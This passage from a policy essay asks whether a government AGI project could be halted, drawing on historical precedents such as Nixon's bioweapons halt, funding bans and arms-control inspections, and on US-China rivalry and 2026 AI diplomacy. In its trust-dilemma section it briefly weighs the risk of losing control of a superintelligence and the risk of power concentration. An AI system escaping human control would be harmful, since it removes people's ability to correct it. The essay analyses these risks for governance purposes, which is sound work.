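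The Joint Chiefs opposed Nixon, and the admiral who represented them in the review confirmed that they wanted to keep a full biological capability. But they had few allies. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird, who had asked for the review, and the president's scientific advisers favoured ending the offensive programme. In 1978, by contrast, the energy secretary, the Joint Chiefs and both laboratory directors all pressed Carter in the same direction.

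Nixon's halt lasted for several reasons. Many officers doubted that germs were much use on a battlefield, because they act slowly and the wind can carry them back. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to discourage a weapon that poorer countries might be able to afford. The workforce was small, and some staff could stay on because the Army kept its defensive research at Fort Detrick and Nixon turned part of the site into a cancer research centre in 1971.

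The halt also became difficult to undo. The Army destroyed its stocks of germs in the early 1970s, and in 1975 the United States ratified a treaty that banned biological weapons. To restart the programme, a later president would have had to rebuild the arsenal and break or leave the treaty. An AGI project would have to delete its models' weights and dismantle its computers to make a halt that hard to reverse, and people would still know how to train the models.

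Even so, a CIA official disobeyed Nixon's order and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a laboratory in Washington. The agency's director learned of it only years later, and a Senate investigation revealed it in 1975. A researcher at an AGI project who wanted to keep a forbidden model would need to hide some storage devices, though using the model would require chips that are harder to hide.

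The same corps was responsible for chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon decided on both in the same review. For chemical weapons, he renounced only the first use of lethal gases and kept the stockpile. Soldiers had more faith in chemical weapons than in biological ones, the Soviet Union had large stocks of them, and the Joint Chiefs cared more about keeping them. The United States began making new chemical weapons in 1987. The president had the same legal authority over both programmes, so that authority cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The most likely explanation is that officials thought chemical weapons were more useful.

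If that is right, Nixon's decision is weak evidence that one order could stop a state AGI project. He gave up a weapon that few officials thought they needed. A government would start an AGI project because it thought AGI would be decisive, and its officials would probably fight for it much as the Joint Chiefs fought for nuclear testing. Nixon's example would be more relevant if an incident with a powerful model convinced the military that it could not control AGI well enough to use it.

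### When the government only stops paying

Sometimes the government restrains work it doesn't own by refusing to fund it rather than banning it. On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch. Some scientists had been warning about such work since 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A run of accidents at federal laboratories in summer 2014, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to anthrax, made the warnings harder to dismiss.

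The pause affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Over the next three years the agency let 10 of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the affected scientists had argued that the pause was too broad and was stopping work on vaccines and animal models of disease. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after the government created a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them.

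This did restrain research without a new law, because most academic virologists depended on federal grants and their universities had little choice but to comply. It also lasted much longer than the three-month pause in the Meridian example. But nearly half the projects obtained exemptions, and they got them from the same agency that had judged the research worth funding. An AGI project that could exempt its own training runs might do so at least as freely.

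The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join the pause. In May 2025 Trump again paused federal funding for dangerous virus research and told officials to work out how to govern such research when it was done without that funding. More than a decade after the first pause, the United States still had no general system for doing so.

A congressional ban on funding can last for decades. Since 1996, the Dickey–Wicker amendment has barred the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, from funding research that destroys human embryos or the creation of embryos for research. The amendment is a clause in the department's annual budget, and Congress has renewed it every year, under both parties.

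The ban has lasted partly because many religious voters believe that destroying an embryo is wrong, and they watch how their representatives vote. Congress also finds it easier to copy last year's clause into the new budget than to reopen the argument. Annual budgets have therefore helped to keep a programme stopped, although they are usually thought to favour whoever wants a programme to continue. A halt to a state AGI project might last in the same way if enough voters cared about it and Congress wrote it into the budget early.

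The amendment did not stop the research itself. In 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. The company Geron paid for much of the work, which Thomson did in a separate laboratory to avoid using equipment bought with federal grants. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research, largely because federal money was restricted.

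Federal officials also found a way to fund part of the field. In 1999, lawyers at the health department decided that the funding ban covered work on embryos but not work on stem cells that someone else had already taken from them. President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines in 2001, and President Obama widened it in 2009. A federal appeals court later upheld the lawyers' reading. A ban on funding "frontier training" would invite the same kind of argument. Officials could say, for instance, that a company had trained the original model and the government was only paying to improve it.

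If Congress stopped funding a government AGI programme running alongside private ones, the companies could carry on with their own money. Some of the government's researchers would probably join them, just as stem cell scientists moved to California.

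## Does rivalry with China change the comparison?

Congress stopped American nuclear tests only after the Soviet Union had dissolved, whereas China is still competing with the United States to develop AGI. If Americans expect China to continue, they have a reason to oppose a halt whether the government or private companies do the work. But a state project might change how hard China tries to catch up, and how easily the United States could join an agreement for both countries to stop.

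### Who uses the argument, and for what

Company leaders and officials cite China when they oppose limits on AI. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks did so in May 2026, when they called Trump about his planned reviews of new models. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

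Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force works under the same pressure. After the force first met in October, the conservative site RedState (2026) described his task as keeping America ahead in the race while working out whether and how to contain the technology.

Fear of China can also be a reason for restraint. The Commerce Department's June directive took Fable off the market partly because Chinese military intelligence might have used it. On 16 November the department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Officials who fear China want to control who uses American technology, but they don't want to slow the training of new models. Still, the fear didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from each briefly pausing some of their training in 2026 while Chinese companies continued theirs.

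How long a country can pause AGI development on its own without falling behind depends on its lead. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and China keeps working at the same pace. A three-month pause would leave a lead of six months, but a two-year halt would put the United States 15 months behind. If a state project widened the lead to a year, the United States could pause for only three months longer. A president unwilling to let China overtake the United States could therefore order a long halt only if China stopped too, whether the American laboratories were state-owned or private.

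### How China might respond to a state project

A state project might widen the American lead, as Forethought's note suggests, but it could also make China try harder. Chinese officials now see several American companies competing for customers. If Congress founded a project to race to AGI, as the US-China Commission recommended, those officials would have much clearer evidence that the United States wanted AGI for strategic advantage.

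Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think China could respond violently to an American project to build superintelligence. They start from the belief of race advocates that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. To be decisive against a nuclear power, that advantage would have to undermine the rival's ability to retaliate. China would then have a reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike that it hoped would not start a nuclear war. If Chinese spies could steal the models, China might not need to attack, but the American lead would disappear. Moving the project to a few secure sites would make theft harder but an attack easier.

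They consider three ways the United States might escape this danger. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's electricity use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win the race itself, which would require the race to be close.

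The third possibility is awkward for Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States gives up part of a large lead to be more cautious. A lead large enough for that might also frighten China into sabotage. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war.

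Other scholars doubt that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because nobody could test one realistically and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, each country has less to fear from the other's project. But Karl Mueller points out in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a false belief could still lead to an attack.

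Sarah Kreps thinks that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither country knows what the other can do, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed encourages developers to cut corners on safety and security. A secret state project could have both problems, with developers rushing while China doesn't know what they can do. Private companies publish test results and advertise their products, which gives Chinese officials some idea of their progress, though less if the companies keep their best models in-house.

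It isn't clear how much state ownership would change China's view. Beijing may already regard the leading companies as instruments of American policy, and the US government can try to widen the lead without taking them over. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips. When the Commerce Department tightened its chip limits in November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A state project whose stated purpose was to race would probably alarm China more than today's industry does. A smaller public programme alongside the companies might make little difference.

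### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. People often describe an AI race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

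They illustrate this with invented payoffs, in which higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

(In the two unequal cells, they appear to print the other player's number first, the reverse of the usual convention.)

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by also racing and 0 by holding back. If both countries are holding back, or both are racing, neither would want to change course alone.

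With these numbers, the United States needs very little trust in China to justify holding back. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent.

But other payoffs give very different answers. If being left behind were a disaster worth −50 instead of 0, the United States would need to be more than 86 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. If winning the race alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever China did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

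The argument therefore holds only if winning alone is much worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons to think so: the race could start a war, the winner could lose control of its superintelligence, and whoever controlled it could seize power at home. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that a decisive advantage would require extremely rapid progress, which is when control would be hardest. Someone who expects the United States to keep control, and China not to attack, would value winning more highly.

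They also assume that governments understand the risks and care most about their country's survival. This assumption is least convincing for the third danger, because a concentration of power that would be a disaster for American democracy might appeal to the person who expected to hold it, in Washington or Beijing. The argument is also weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, a country might gain more from using AGI throughout its economy than from building it first, so it would give up more by holding back. The table also treats each country as a single player, which fits a merged state project better than several competing companies.

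Verification could help even without much trust. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent, stopping would be the better choice.

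### Joining a verified agreement

A president could order a state project to obey an agreement with China, but he would normally need a new law to bind private companies and let inspectors into their data centres. If he submitted the agreement as a formal treaty, he would need 67 votes in the Senate whoever owned the laboratories.

But a government that can bind its own project can also hide it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded a secret programme to make them, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the work had continued. A private company could cheat too, but it would have to deceive its own government or get its help.

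Researchers disagree about how easily inspectors could verify a limit on AI. Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful, because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in an arms-control "dead zone", because military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often work identically. They argue that inspectors would have to see so many military and commercial secrets that neither country would let them in.

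Which of these views is right could depend partly on the form of the project. A merged project on a few guarded sites would be relatively easy to distinguish from civilian work, whereas in the private industry a single training run can produce both a commercial product and a military tool. A merger could therefore make it clearer what inspectors had to watch, but it could also give the government more reason to keep them out.

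#### Chemical plants

Private companies sometimes support inspections. American chemical manufacturers supported the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it allowed international inspectors into their plants. Their trade association had advised the negotiators for years, and some companies had hosted trial inspections. They helped shape rules that protected their trade secrets, for example by letting a plant cover sensitive equipment.

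They also had money at stake, because the treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. The association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports. In April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

Applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to companies took longer. Congress did not pass the law needed to do so until October 1998, and inspectors did not start visiting commercial plants until 2000. The law required a warrant if an owner refused to let them in. It also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A secret AGI project would be well placed to use an exception like that.

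The government had let inspectors into its own chemical weapons sites in 1997, three years before they began inspecting the companies. But the Army did not finish destroying its declared weapons until 2023, long after the treaty's deadline, partly because people living nearby objected to burning them.

#### Drug companies

The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The American drug companies' trade association objected to routine visits because its members feared that visitors might learn a valuable manufacturing process or take a microbe that a company had spent years developing.

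In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator said that it would do little to catch cheats and would endanger companies' secrets and the government's work on biological defence.

The companies' objections probably helped to defeat the protocol, but it is hard to say how much, because the government also had secrets to protect. That September *The New York Times* revealed several classified biodefence projects. In one, officials had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but they would not have wanted to explain it to foreign inspectors. The government would still have had that reason to reject the protocol if it had owned the drug companies.

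AI laboratories resemble the drug companies in that their models' weights are valuable and easy to copy. But inspectors looking for large training runs might need only records of how a data centre had used its chips, and a large data centre is at least as hard to hide as a chemical plant. AI companies would also be more likely to cooperate if they had helped write the rules and if staying outside cost them sales.

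Vaynman and Volpe suggest using similar incentives to create an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, according to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Members would follow common standards that made military AI recognisable, and companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets. The cartel would not halt training, but the threat of losing markets might help to enforce a halt. That threat would have less effect on a state project, which would have few customers to lose.

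### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China called them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which are nearly the same apart from the name. Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

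Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first discussion that month. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

Before that round, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

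No written statement from the talks included the agreement that Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

It was also still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

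None of these commitments limits training. At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said people had to watch the technology carefully. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

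Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. An American state project could skip the first step, because its staff would already report to the government. But a president might be very reluctant to tell Beijing that a secret project had lost control of a model, especially if he thought China might use any resulting delay to catch up.
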